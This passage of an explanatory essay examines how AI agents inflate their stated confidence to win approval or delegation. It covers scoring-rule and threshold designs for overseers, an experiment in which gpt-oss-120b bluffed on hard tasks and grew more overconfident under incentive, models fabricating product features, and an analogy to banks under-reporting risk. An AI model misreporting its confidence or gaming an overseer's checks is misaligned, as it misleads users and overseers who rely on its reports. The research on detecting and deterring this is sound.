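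If a charge were possible, it would also be more sensitive to mistakes about the prize. Suppose the overseer moves the bar back to 0.4 and charges 0.09, in the same units as the prize ratio, for each approval:

| True prize ratio | Lowest p approved, bar at 0.7 | Loss per case | Lowest p approved, bar at 0.4 plus charge | Loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.62 | 0.125 |
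| 0.09 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.025 | 0.14 | 0.175 |

If the true ratio is 0.16, the charge leaves a prize of 0.07, which is enough to offset the penalty for exaggerating by 0.26. If the true ratio is 0.04, the charge exceeds the value of approval, and the agent understates its confidence to avoid being approved. With the raised bar, the same mistakes move the cut-off by only 0.1. The difference again arises because small lies carry very small penalties, so even a small prize left over after the charge offsets the penalty for a comparatively large lie.

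A developer can also reduce the agent's incentive to exaggerate its confidence. Lovén and Tarkoma suggest giving accuracy more weight in training or making permission less rewarding, though using scores as training rewards has its own problems. Cutting the ratio of permission's reward to accuracy's weight from 0.09 to 0.01 would lower the necessary confidence threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 and limit exaggeration to 10 percentage points.

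### When the prize is too large for any bar

Raising the bar can offset only a limited prize, because no report can exceed 1. Under the Brier score, an agent at break-even can expect to lose at most (1 − break-even)² by exaggerating. The raised bar therefore works up to a prize ratio of 0.36 when break-even is 0.4, but only up to 0.04 when break-even is 0.8. This makes it weakest where the overseer most needs it, on tasks where mistakes are serious and only very reliable actions should go ahead.

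With the earlier costs, which put break-even at 0.8, and a prize ratio of 0.09, the formula gives an impossible bar of 1.1. The highest possible bar, which requires the agent to claim certainty, lets through every action with p above 0.7. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the overseer can still keep out everything below 0.8 by approving only a random fraction of the claims of certainty and rejecting all other claims. Here the fraction is 0.04/0.09, or 44%. With this smaller chance of approval, the agent no longer benefits from falsely claiming certainty about any action below break-even.

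The drawback of this exactness is that 56% of the good actions now go to review. If p is spread evenly, random approval is worth 0.044 more per case than reviewing everything, while approving every claim of certainty is worth 0.075 more, even though it lets some bad actions through. Lovén and Tarkoma prove only that their scheme is the best of those that let no bad actions through.

The logarithmic score has no such limit. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what happened, so an agent that claims certainty and then fails receives an infinite penalty. However large the prize, some bar below 1 will therefore work. In Lovén and Tarkoma's example, with a break-even of 0.6 and a ratio of 0.04, the bar is 0.73. With a break-even of 0.8 and a ratio of 0.09, where the Brier score fails, the bar is about 0.93.

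This advantage is smaller in practice. At a break-even of 0.8 and a prize ratio of 1, the bar would be about 0.9994, and few language models state their confidence that finely. Developers also can't train on infinite penalties, and capping reports at 0.99 to avoid them would bring back a limit on the prize ratio, at about 0.43 for a break-even of 0.8.

### How sharply approval must rise

The rule described so far never grants approval at a confidence of 0.69 and always grants it at 0.7. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the probability of approval can also rise gradually with confidence, provided it rises steeply enough.

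In the main example, a report r between 0.4 and 0.7 can have an approval probability of at most (r − 0.4)²/0.09. Anything higher would make lying worthwhile for actions just below break-even. The probability must also reach 1 at a report of 0.7, because that is where agents just above break-even stop exaggerating. Near 0.7, the permitted maximum rises at a rate of 2 × 0.3/0.09, or about 6.7. A continuous rule must be at least this steep somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7, which means that one extra percentage point of reported confidence adds nearly seven points to the chance of approval there. A straight line from 0 at 0.55 to 1 at 0.7 has exactly this slope and sorts every action correctly.

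With half that slope, the line would start at 0.4. An agent with a confidence of 0.35 would report 0.5 and get approval a third of the time, while an agent with a confidence of 0.45 would report 0.6 and get it two-thirds of the time. The overseer would lose about 0.014 per case, or less than 2% of the gain from perfect screening. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that for slopes just below the critical one, the smallest achievable loss grows with the cube of the shortfall. Overseers should therefore worry more about misjudging the prize than about the shape of the rule, especially since most deferral rules in software are hard cutoffs.

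### When a stopped action leaves nothing to score

The model scores every report, including those on actions the overseer stops. But a patch that never goes live has no outcome unless somebody tests it separately.

Scoring only approved actions would change the agent's incentives. If the agent receives a Brier penalty after each approved action and nothing after a stopped one, it will weigh the prize against the entire expected penalty. In the main example, it would seek approval only when p was above 0.9. If the developer gave a bonus of 1 minus the penalty, the agent would seek approval for every action, however bad. Adding a constant to the score makes no difference when every report is scored, but when only approved actions are scored, it raises or lowers the prize for approval.

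Experts with no stake in the decision can face the same problem. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power, and credit the basic insight to Othman and Sandholm. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays her only for improving the forecast for the option it chooses. If she is honest, it chooses wind, where she has nothing to add, and she earns nothing. If she claims wind is hopeless, it chooses solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The company then makes the investment she considers worse.

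Chen and colleagues prove that a market of such experts can reward honesty in every case only if each option has some chance of being chosen, however small. The decision-maker must then divide each score by the probability of the choice she made. They compare this to an overworked teaching assistant who grades one randomly chosen question per exam and scales up the mark. An overseer could do something similar by letting through a random 5% of the requests that fall below the bar and counting each of their scores twenty times. This would remove the distortion from missing outcomes, but the approval prize would remain.

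Randomizing decisions would also deliberately let some bad actions through. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) warns that small probabilities make the payments highly variable and expose the decision-maker to large losses in the worst case. It proposes asking for forecasts of a proxy instead, so that the decision-maker doesn't have to randomize. For a patch, the proxy could be the result of hidden tests, which the overseer can run whether or not the patch goes live, though the scores would then be only as informative as the tests.

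### How many outcomes it takes to notice

An overseer needs many outcomes to catch exaggeration by comparing an agent's reports with its results. She can't detect it from a single report of 0.7, because an agent that really had a 70% chance would report the same number. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that detecting an inflation of size d takes on the order of 1/d² outcomes. Chance alone typically moves the observed success rate over n outcomes by up to about 0.5/√n, so n must be about 1/d² for a gap of d to be twice that size.

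With p spread evenly in the main example, reports of 0.7 come true 55% of the time, a gap of 0.15. The overseer would need about 45 outcomes at that level to detect it. If the developer reduced the prize ratio to 0.01 and the overseer lowered the bar to 0.5, the gap would shrink to 0.05 and she would need about 400. No test that uses only outcomes can avoid this increase. If an agent rarely takes a certain kind of risk, its overseer may never collect enough outcomes of that kind to detect the gap.

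A gap doesn't prove gaming either, since the agents on SWE-bench Pro overstated their success with nothing to gain from it. A cluster of reports exactly at the bar is better evidence. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that agents who exaggerate all give the same report, which a smooth spread of honest beliefs would not produce. But language models tend to favour a few round numbers, so a cluster at 0.7 could form without any gaming. The overseer could move the bar to 0.73 and see whether the cluster moves too.

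Detection must also have consequences to change the agent's behaviour. Lovén and Tarkoma's model covers a single decision, but they suggest that a credible threat to withdraw autonomy would make approval worth less to the agent. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies repeated decisions, where an agent that exaggerates its confidence in one decision risks its reputation with the user in later ones.

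## An experiment in which a language model is paid for being trusted

An overseer who scores every report can penalise exaggeration, as in the approval model, but most people who use an AI agent can't score its reports. They can only stop using an agent that lets them down, so the agent's main reason to be honest is its reputation. Arghal and colleagues ask whether reputation is enough to keep an agent honest. They analyse a game in which an agent earns money only when a user trusts it with a task, and then put a language model in the agent's place.

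The same incentive appears when agents hire other agents. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) gives the example of a planning agent that picks a contract-summarising agent from a public registry and gets a fluent but wrong summary. Every provider in such a registry has a reason to overstate what its agent can do, and the buyer can't see the model behind the description.

### The rules of the game

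A user has a task to do in each of two rounds. The agent privately learns its chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. The user can then do the task herself, which takes effort but always works, or pay the agent a fee, which it keeps even if it fails. If she does the task herself, the agent earns nothing and she never learns whether it would have succeeded.

In the version used for the experiment, a completed task is worth 1 to the user, her own effort costs 0.50 and the agent's fee is 0.10. If the agent has a chance p of succeeding, delegating the task is worth p − 0.10 to her. Doing it herself is worth 0.50, so she should delegate when p is above 0.60. The agent succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones, so delegating an easy task is worth 0.75 to her and delegating a hard one is worth 0.05.

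The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how able it is. A strategic agent reports whatever earns it the most in fees. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, while a less able one finds only 20% easy. The user updates her beliefs about both traits after each report and each outcome she sees.

A strategic agent maximises a weighted sum of its two fees, with weights that add up to 1. An agent that puts more weight on the first fee is more short-sighted. The second round can represent the agent's whole future with this user.

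### Why honest reporting breaks down

Suppose the user believes every report. When the agent reports high confidence, she concludes that the task is easy, and because the agent fails at 15% of easy tasks, she attributes any failure to bad luck. An agent that reports high confidence on a hard task will probably fail, but she won't be able to tell that failure from one that follows an honest report.

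Lying about a hard task earns the agent a fee now and makes it look more able later, because able agents have more easy tasks and so send more high reports. If the user starts by assuming a 50% chance that the agent is able, a high report raises that chance to 80% and a low report cuts it to 20%.

Honesty is therefore not an equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side would gain by departing). If the user expects honesty, a strategic agent should lie. Arghal and colleagues prove this for both rounds. The second round is simpler because the agent has no future business to protect. The proof for the first round assumes that the two sides don't end up in a second-round outcome that both would prefer to leave.

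### When a reputation holds the agent back

A user who assumes that every strategic agent always claims high confidence may still find it worthwhile to delegate, because some high reports come from honest agents and some of the strategic agents' tasks are easy. The last three columns of the table show how likely she thinks the agent is to succeed after a high report, if she starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the agent is able. She delegates when her estimate is above 60%.

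| Her belief that the agent is honest | First round | Second round, if the agent succeeded | Second round, if it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56% | (never delegated) | (never delegated) |
| 50% | 62% | 68% | 45% |
| 70% | 69% | 74% | 50% |
| 90% | 79% | 81% | 62% |

At 90%, the agent's reputation is what Arghal and colleagues call "robust", meaning the user would still delegate after a failure. A strategic agent with a robust reputation therefore claims high confidence on every hard task, however much it values the future.

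At 50% and 70%, the reputation is fragile, because the agent keeps it after a success but loses it after a failure. An agent that bluffs on a hard task earns the first fee but has an 85% chance of losing the second. An agent that admits the task is hard gives up the first fee but secures the second. This is because a user who expects every strategic agent to bluff will take the admission as proof of honesty. Always bluffing is worthwhile only if the weight on the first fee is more than 0.85 times the weight on the second, which means the first fee's weight must be above 0.46.

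A reputation is exposed if the user would stop delegating after one high report, whatever the outcome. With these payoffs, that happens only in a narrow range where she thinks the agent is probably honest but almost certainly not able. The agent must then choose between a fee now and a fee later, so it always bluffs if it puts a weight above 0.5 on the fee now.

More patient agents also bluff, but less often. If they never bluffed, the user would go back to blaming failures on bad luck, and bluffing would be safe again. When the user is 70% sure that the agent is honest, the agent bluffs on 33% of hard tasks in equilibrium, just often enough that one failure leaves her undecided about delegating again. When she is 80% sure, the rate rises to 55%, because a more trusting user forgives more readily. Making the agent even more patient doesn't lower these rates; it only changes how often the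 user forgives a failure.

The rate doesn't always rise with trust, though. When trust is 50%, the rate is 65%, for a different reason. Admitting that a task is hard makes the agent look less able, so the agent keeps her trust only if the admission is strong evidence of honesty. It is strong evidence only if strategic agents seldom make the same admission.

A strategic agent could also gain by understating its confidence, because if the user does the task herself, she sees no failure that could damage the agent's reputation. But reporting low confidence on an easy task gives up a fee unless she treats a low report at least as well as a high one. Honest agents always report high confidence on easy tasks, so a low report can be the better sign of honesty only if she believes that most agents are strategic. Arghal and colleagues prove that, whatever the fee, strategic agents don't under-report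 in equilibrium if she thinks the agent is more likely honest than not. When they do under-report, they report low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on some of the hard ones.

### What the language model reported

Arghal and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The prompt explained the payoffs and described the user as rational but concerned only with the current round. It also gave the model its exact chance of success, 0.85 or 0.15, so any false report was deliberate. The model was told that it was a strategic, high-ability agent and that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth.

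The researchers tested each of 25 combinations of the user's beliefs about honesty and ability with each of four weights on the first fee, for a total of 100 situations. In each situation, they asked the model for 20 reports on an easy task and 20 on a hard one. Before each report, the model had to state how much it expected to earn in each round from either answer.

The model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98.3% of the easy ones. It bluffed on at least half of the hard tasks in 75 of the 100 situations. It rarely understated its confidence, so the experiment provides little evidence about the theory of under-reporting.

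The overall rate hides large differences from the theory. The table gives the percentage of hard tasks on which the model claimed high confidence.

| Weight on the first fee | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust reputation: predicted | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Robust reputation: measured | 55 | 64 | 58 | 75 |
| Fragile reputation: predicted | 57 | 57 | 57 | 100 |
| Fragile reputation: measured | 57 | 59 | 53 | 69 |
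| User too distrustful to delegate: measured | 38 | 50 | 46 | 53 |

The model bluffed more once the weight on the first fee passed 0.46, as the theory predicts for a fragile reputation. But its bluffing increased in the same way when its reputation was robust and there was nothing to protect. The close match for fragile reputations at low weights is also partly coincidence, because the predicted rates for individual combinations of beliefs range from 14% to 93%, while the model's rates hardly varied among them.

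The model's stated expectations help explain the difference. When they made one option worth more than the other, the model chose the better option 95% of the time. But its expectations were too pessimistic. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model's estimate of that chance averaged 68%, and when the second fee was guaranteed, its estimate of that fee was less than half the actual amount. A model that predicted the user more accurately would have had reason to bluff more.

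### How much depends on the prompt

The model is told that it is a strategic agent and that such agents may misreport, and it is asked for the answer that earns the most, so a false report could come from obedience as much as from self-interest. Testing a prompt that describes the fee without calling the model a strategic agent would show how much of the bluffing the fee alone causes.

Smaller changes in wording also made a difference. Arghal and colleagues ran six versions of the prompt and report bluffing rates for five, which range from 56% to 86% of hard tasks. Their main result comes from the version that produced the least bluffing. Adding a question about what the user was likely to do cut the rate by about 21 percentage points in a matched comparison. The model consistently exaggerated across the versions, but its response to trust and to the future depended on the prompt's wording.

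Wording can change a model's choices even when the model isn't acting strategically. *Nudgeability* (2026) compared confident with doubtful language in prompts that let models either answer a question or delegate it. Across 18 experiments with open-weight models, the wording changed the delegation rate by a median of 20.6 percentage points. Whether a model changed its choice on a question had little to do with whether it could answer that question. A change of that size in the Confidence Game is therefore weak evidence that a model has reasoned about its reputation.

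### The test on mathematics questions

In a second experiment, the model had to judge how likely its own answers were to be correct. Arghal and colleagues asked it multiple-choice mathematics questions twice, once on their own and once as a task in the first round of the game, where it again had the strategic role. They collected 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 questions, with the model's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

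| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers that were right | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence (gap between the two) | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |

Like most of the models described earlier, the model was already overconfident without the game, and the game doubled the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy. Nearly two-thirds of the increase came from worse answers and about a third from higher stated confidence, so the doubling overstates how much the incentive inflated the model's stated confidence. Arghal and colleagues couldn't establish why accuracy fell. They tried shortening the game prompt, removing the limit on answer length and dropping the instruction to reason about the user, but accuracy still fell each time.

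The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers also halved, so the reports became much less useful for deciding what to delegate. In the game, 56% of the reports were exactly 1. When the model reported a confidence of 0.9 or above, its answers were right 87% of the time if the researchers asked plainly, but 74% of the time in the game.

When the model gave a confidence below 0.6 in answer to the plain question, it reported at least 0.6 in the game in 65% of cases. Some of those reports might have risen even without the game, because the model's answers vary between attempts and a low first answer is likely to be followed by a higher one. Asking the plain question a second time would show how often this happens.

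### Why a wary user can't recover the loss

Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much the model's exaggeration would reduce a user's payoff. They compared her payoff with what she would get from an honest agent and from having no agent. On average, a user who took the reports at face value lost 68% of the gain an honest agent would have brought her.

A user who knew how often the agent bluffs still could not recover most of the loss, because 71% of it is information that the reports no longer contain.

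Suppose that in a single round, half of all tasks are easy, half of all agents are honest, and strategic agents claim high confidence on every easy task and 56% of the hard ones. If all agents were honest, the user would average 0.625 per task, compared with 0.50 if she did every task herself. With this mixture, agents claim high confidence on all the easy tasks and 28% of the hard ones. A user who trusts these claims delegates all of those tasks and averages 0.562, about half the gain she would get with only honest agents.

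A user who knows the bluffing rate calculates that a task with a high report has a 70% chance of success. That is above 60%, so she too delegates all of these tasks and averages 0.562. She knows that more than a fifth of them are hard, but she can't tell from the reports which ones. Knowing the rate helps her only when it changes what she does. If high reports were unreliable enough, she would do better to ignore them. She could then avoid being exploited, but she would get no benefit from the agent.

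The share of the loss that she can't recover therefore grows with her trust, from 59% when she thinks the agent has a 10% chance of being honest to 95% when she thinks the chance is 90%. Scepticism can also leave a user worse off than believing everything. This happens if every agent is strategic, more than about 73% are able, and the user knows the bluffing rate but underestimates the agents' ability.

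More capable agents reduce the loss but don't eliminate it. When every agent is strategic and none are able, a trusting user loses 562% of the potential gain, which leaves her far worse off than with no agent. If all are able, she loses 36%. She breaks even when about 64% are able.

These figures depend partly on assumptions. The researchers measured only the first round and assumed that strategic agents always bluff in the second, where about two-thirds of the trusting user's loss occurs. They also applied the high-ability agent's bluffing rate to less able agents, although the model bluffed 11 percentage points less when they told it, in a smaller test, that its ability was low, so the estimated loss is somewhat too high. The user is also simulated, using a formula that updates beliefs perfectly and never delegates a task just to learn about the agent.

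A real user could also check the agent's work, which would give her new information rather than a new interpretation of what she already had. *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* (Doula, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers should treat an AI system's stated uncertainty as part of a repeated game with the user, because it affects when she relies on the system and when she verifies its answers. In a pilot study with 180 people, feedback after every item and a scoring rule for the participants' own decisions increased verification and roughly halved blind acceptance of wrong advice. The AI system reported uncertainty in a fixed way, so the study doesn't show what would happen if the system adapted to more careful users.

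### Models that exaggerate openly

In a different experiment, models with a reason to mislead still revealed almost everything they knew. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave a model a number between 0 and 1 and asked it to send a message to someone trying to guess it. The model's payoff was highest if the guess was too high by a fixed amount, which the researchers call its bias. They collected 39,569 messages from eight models.

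In theory, the adviser can't credibly report exact numbers, because it would inflate them if the listener believed them. In the most informative equilibrium, it states only a broad range, and with a bias of 0.12 it can distinguish just two ranges. The models instead reported the true number plus the bias. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling them to maximise their payoff or to be honest made almost no difference.

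Those reports aren't strictly honest, but a listener who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth. She can't do that in the Confidence Game, where the agent gives the same report whether the task is easy or it is bluffing. The payoffs may explain part of the difference. The advisers gained from moving the guess by a small, fixed amount, while the agent in the Confidence Game earns its fee only if the user's confidence in it passes a threshold. The experiments also used different models and instructions, so we can't tell from them how much the payoffs matter.

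Hasani Balyani and colleagues also found that some models followed the strategic theory only when prompted. When told how many ranges the equilibrium had, the models trained to reason at length stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other models almost never did. A test that gives a model no strategic guidance may therefore miss what the model could do with guidance. The prompt in the Confidence Game included a good deal of it.

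Other tests found that honesty varies by model and situation. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) placed two models in an auction where bidding truthfully is the best strategy. Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value in all 30 trials. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one, although its bids were usually close, so a model may not report accurately even when honesty is its best strategy. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), AI traders with private information could comment publicly on a market, and they were most deceptive and guarded in the first round. One would expect an agent building a reputation to wait until the end to lie.

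### When a damaged reputation changes behaviour

The Confidence Game stopped after the first report, so the model had to imagine losing its reputation. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated marketplace where models could actually lose theirs. Four language models wrote product listings over several rounds. Misled buyers sometimes complained, complaints lowered the seller's rating, and a lower rating meant fewer sales. When competing for sales, the models invented product features in most listings, even when told to be honest.

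The lower rating alone barely changed the rate of fabrication. Fabrication fell only when a drop in the rating also triggered a short note telling the model to watch its reputation and sales and reconsider its recent changes. With the note kept in memory, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points for the two open models and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed ones. A generic note at the same moments had no effect. When the prompt explained that fabrication would damage the rating, the models talked about correcting themselves but kept inventing features at a rate of about 50%.

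Yang and colleagues conclude that the models became honest out of self-interest. But a version of the note that appeared every round also made models honest when lying carried no penalty, so they may have been responding to the reminder as much as to the lost sales. Either way, reputation restrained the models only after something connected the lost sales to their own conduct. The theory of the Confidence Game assumes that an agent makes this connection by itself.

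Penalties for failure also fall on honest agents, which sometimes fail. In the marketplace, a strong flat penalty for complaints reduced honest sellers' sales by 9%, because some satisfied buyers complained by mistake. Yang and colleagues avoided this by ignoring complaints up to the rate that an honest seller normally receives. A marketplace can estimate that rate from thousands of sales by many sellers, but a user who has delegated a handful of tasks to one agent has no such baseline.

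## Banks that report their own risk to their regulator

Bank supervisors do have such a baseline. Large banks estimate the risk of their own trading, and the estimate helps determine how much capital they must hold. The supervisor can then compare the estimate with the bank's actual profit or loss each trading day. This is the closest real-world case to a deferral rule that relies on an agent's own confidence report, with the bank as the agent and its supervisor as the overseer.

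Capital is the shareholders' money in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. A bank with too little capital must either raise more, which is expensive, or shrink its business. Reporting less risk lowers the amount of capital a bank must hold, much as reporting more confidence gets an AI agent permission to act.

### From reported risk to required capital

The bank reports its value-at-risk, or VaR. A one-day VaR of $50 million at the 99% level means the bank expects to lose more than $50 million on only one trading day in a hundred. The bank calculates the figure with its own statistical model, which the supervisor has to approve.

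*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) describes how the VaR determines the capital requirement. The bank scales its VaR to a ten-day period, usually by multiplying it by the square root of ten, and holds capital of at least three times the average over the last 60 days. A VaR of $50 million therefore requires about $474 million of capital. If the bank reported $40 million instead, it would need about $95 million less.

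Supervisors check the model by backtesting, which compares each day's VaR with that day's result. A day on which the loss exceeds the VaR is an exception. Each quarter, the supervisor counts the exceptions over the past 250 trading days. An accurate model should average 2.5, and too many raise the multiplier above three. The steps in the multiplier come from *Application guidance* by the Basel Committee, the international body that sets standards for bank supervision. The last two columns show how likely each count is for an accurate model and for one whose VaR covers only 97% of days.

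| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Accurate model (%) | Model covering 97% of days (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 89.2 | 12.8 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 6.7 | 10.9 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 2.7 | 13.8 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.0 | 14.9 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.3 | 14.0 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | under 0.1 | 22.1 |

The multiplier rises in the yellow zone unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, it rises automatically, and the supervisor may forbid the bank to use the model.

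If trading results follow a bell curve, a 97% model's VaR is about a fifth lower than a 99% model's. A bank that understated its risk by that much would still have a one-in-eight chance of a green result after a year.

The higher multiplier doesn't make under-reporting unprofitable either. The Basel Committee set the increases to bring a faulty model's capital requirement back to roughly the right level, not to punish the bank further. A bank that reports its VaR a fifth too low holds about 2.4 times its true VaR, instead of 3 times, until the exceptions accumulate. Its multiplier then averages about 3.63, so it still holds only 2.9 times its true VaR. An honest bank averages 3.05 times, because bad luck sometimes raises its multiplier. Backtesting is therefore not a proper scoring rule, and the deterrent has to come from the extra scrutiny and the risk of losing permission to use the model.

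The Basel Committee's newer standard, *Internal models approach*, raises the multiplier in the same proportions and adds tests for individual trading desks. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must use a standard formula instead of the model. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by failing to produce a figure.

### What happens when capital runs short

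Begley and colleagues collected 497 quarterly observations of VaR and exceptions from the published accounts of 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe, covering 2002 to 2013. They could test the reports' accuracy without knowing how much risk each bank was taking. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, so its losses should still exceed the VaR on one trading day in a hundred, or about 0.63 times a quarter. That rate should be the same whatever the bank's capital, so if exceptions become more common after capital falls, the reports have become less accurate.

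When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, a measure of its typical variation, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. The researchers compared each bank with its own usual record and removed whatever affected all banks in the same quarter, so a permanently poor model or a general market shock can't explain the increase. They estimate that a bank in this position understated its VaR by about 20%. In 2008, 20% of the average capital requirement for trading was roughly $330 million.

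A bank's model could also happen to get worse just as its capital falls. Begley and colleagues tested this at the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank with three or fewer exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to finish the year in the green zone, so it has good reason to be careful. A bank with four to eight will probably end up in the yellow zone anyway, so it has less to lose from another exception. Model quality should not change abruptly at that boundary.

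Banks below the boundary averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, and those above it averaged 2.38. Among banks with two to seven recent exceptions, the averages were 0.50 and 2.48. Low capital also had a stronger effect above the boundary. However, only 24 observations lie above it, and a bank with many recent exceptions may simply have a bad model that keeps failing. In the result's favor, the researchers found no meaningful effect when they moved the boundary to other, artificial values.

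The effect was largest in the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. In that quarter, the same fall in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. The weakest banks' reports were the least reliable at the time when supervisors most needed to know which banks were in danger. The effect was also stronger at banks with large trading businesses and after falls in a bank's share price, when raising capital is harder.

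Outside the crisis, the effect is indistinguishable from zero once the researchers compare each bank with its own average and remove shocks common to all banks. The study therefore shows under-reporting only under stress. This fits the theory of the Confidence Game, in which short-sighted agents bluff more. A bank close to its limit values capital now far more than capital next year, and backtesting raises its capital requirement only after exceptions have accumulated.

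### Under-reporting without a false statement

A bank can lower its reported risk without reporting anything false, because it chooses much of the method. Suppose markets crashed two years ago and have been calm since. A model that uses one year of past prices leaves out the crash, while one that uses three years includes it. Both models are legitimate, but the first produces a lower VaR.

*Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026) uses hand-collected data on how banks model their risk. Reported risk varied systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of historical data. Banks with less capital tended to choose less conservative methods. Banks that used a less conservative simulation method reported lower market risk to the regulator, even though their actual market risk was higher.

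Checking a bank's arithmetic would not reveal this kind of under-reporting, because the bank leaves out history that would raise its risk figure. This resembles strategic ignorance. An AI agent could do something similar if it could choose how to estimate its own confidence, for example by deciding which tests to run or how many times to attempt a problem before reporting. An overseer could prevent some of this by fixing the method in advance.

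### Loans that banks priced as riskier than they reported

Under the model-based approach to lending, a bank also estimates the probability that each borrower will default, and a lower estimate means a lower capital requirement. This estimate is even closer to an agent's confidence report than VaR is, because it gives the probability of a particular event.

*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022) studied individual loans around the time Germany introduced the model-based approach. The banks' estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage point on average. Loans made under this approach defaulted more often and lost more money, yet required less capital.

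The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which Behn and colleagues take as a sign that the banks knew about the risk. If they had honestly mistaken risky borrowers for safe ones, they would have had no obvious reason to charge them more. An overseer of AI agents could similarly compare the confidence an agent reports to get permission with the confidence its other decisions imply.

The under-reporting also shifted lending to large banks that used the new approach, which needed less capital, at the expense of smaller banks that didn't use it. If overseers give more work to agents that report high confidence, exaggeration could spread in the same way.

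### Banks that reported too much risk

Banks have also overstated their risk. From 2002 to 2006, the banks in Begley and colleagues' sample averaged only 0.09 exceptions a quarter, a seventh of the number expected from accurate reports. Bank of New York Mellon had about three exceptions in 12 years, when 30 would have been normal. An earlier study by Berkowitz and O'Brien, cited by Begley and colleagues, found cautious VaR figures at six large American banks between 1998 and 2000.

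Some of this caution may be deliberate, because a bank with plenty of capital gives up little by reporting more risk and avoids the scrutiny that comes with the yellow zone. But there are innocent explanations. A model whose data still include a turbulent period will overestimate losses in a calm one. The Basel Committee also warns that fee income can offset trading losses in the daily results and hide problems with a model.

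Over the whole period, the banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the 0.63 expected if their reports were accurate. A supervisor who looked only at that average would have missed that it was 1.52 during 2007 to 2009 and far below 0.63 before and after. Adding a fixed 20% to every bank's VaR would not have solved the problem, because it would have penalised cautious banks in calm years and raised the worst banks' figures too little in the crisis.

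### A floor that the bank's model can't lower

Supervisors eventually limited how much a bank could gain from its own estimates. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) describes an exercise in which the Basel Committee had 32 large banks assess the same hypothetical loans and other assets. For a bank with a true capital ratio of 10%, the differences between models could move the reported ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction, though for 22 of the banks it moved by no more than one point. The European Central Bank then spent five years inspecting banks' models and produced more than 5,000 findings, but large differences remained.

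The Basel Committee's answer was the output floor. A bank first calculates its risk-weighted assets, which count riskier assets more heavily, and must hold capital equal to a percentage of the total. It may use its own models, but the total can't be less than 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. The regulator writes the formula and assigns the weights, using features such as the type of borrower and any external credit rating. Arnal and Lannoo give an example from the Basel Committee, here with a capital requirement of 8%:

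| Calculation | Risk-weighted assets | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's own models | 76 | 6.08 |
| Standard formula | 140 | 11.20 |
| Floor at 72.5% | 101.5 | 8.12 |
| Floor at 55%, the EU level in 2026 | 77 | 6.16 |

The floor only removes the gain from reporting below 101.5, so a bank whose true figure is 130 can still benefit by reporting 110. It works equally well whether a bank understates its figure deliberately or by mistake, so the supervisor doesn't need to know why the figure is low.

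The drawback is that, below the floor, the requirement no longer reflects real differences in risk. If the formula gives 140 for two banks, and their accurate figures are 76 and 100, both must hold capital against 101.5. Neither can reduce its requirement by replacing a risky loan with a safer one that has the same standard weight. The EU's financial services commissioner says the floor is especially hard on European banks because many of their business customers have no credit rating (The Business Times, *Europe seeking ‘balance’ in review of capital rule ditched by US*).

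The EU's temporary relief for such loans brings back self-reporting. Until the end of 2032, a loan to an unrated company can have a lower weight in the standard formula if the bank estimates the chance of default at 0.5% or less. A bank that believes the chance is 0.6% therefore gains by reporting a slightly lower estimate. The average error that Behn and colleagues found in German banks' estimates was at least as large as the 0.5% threshold.

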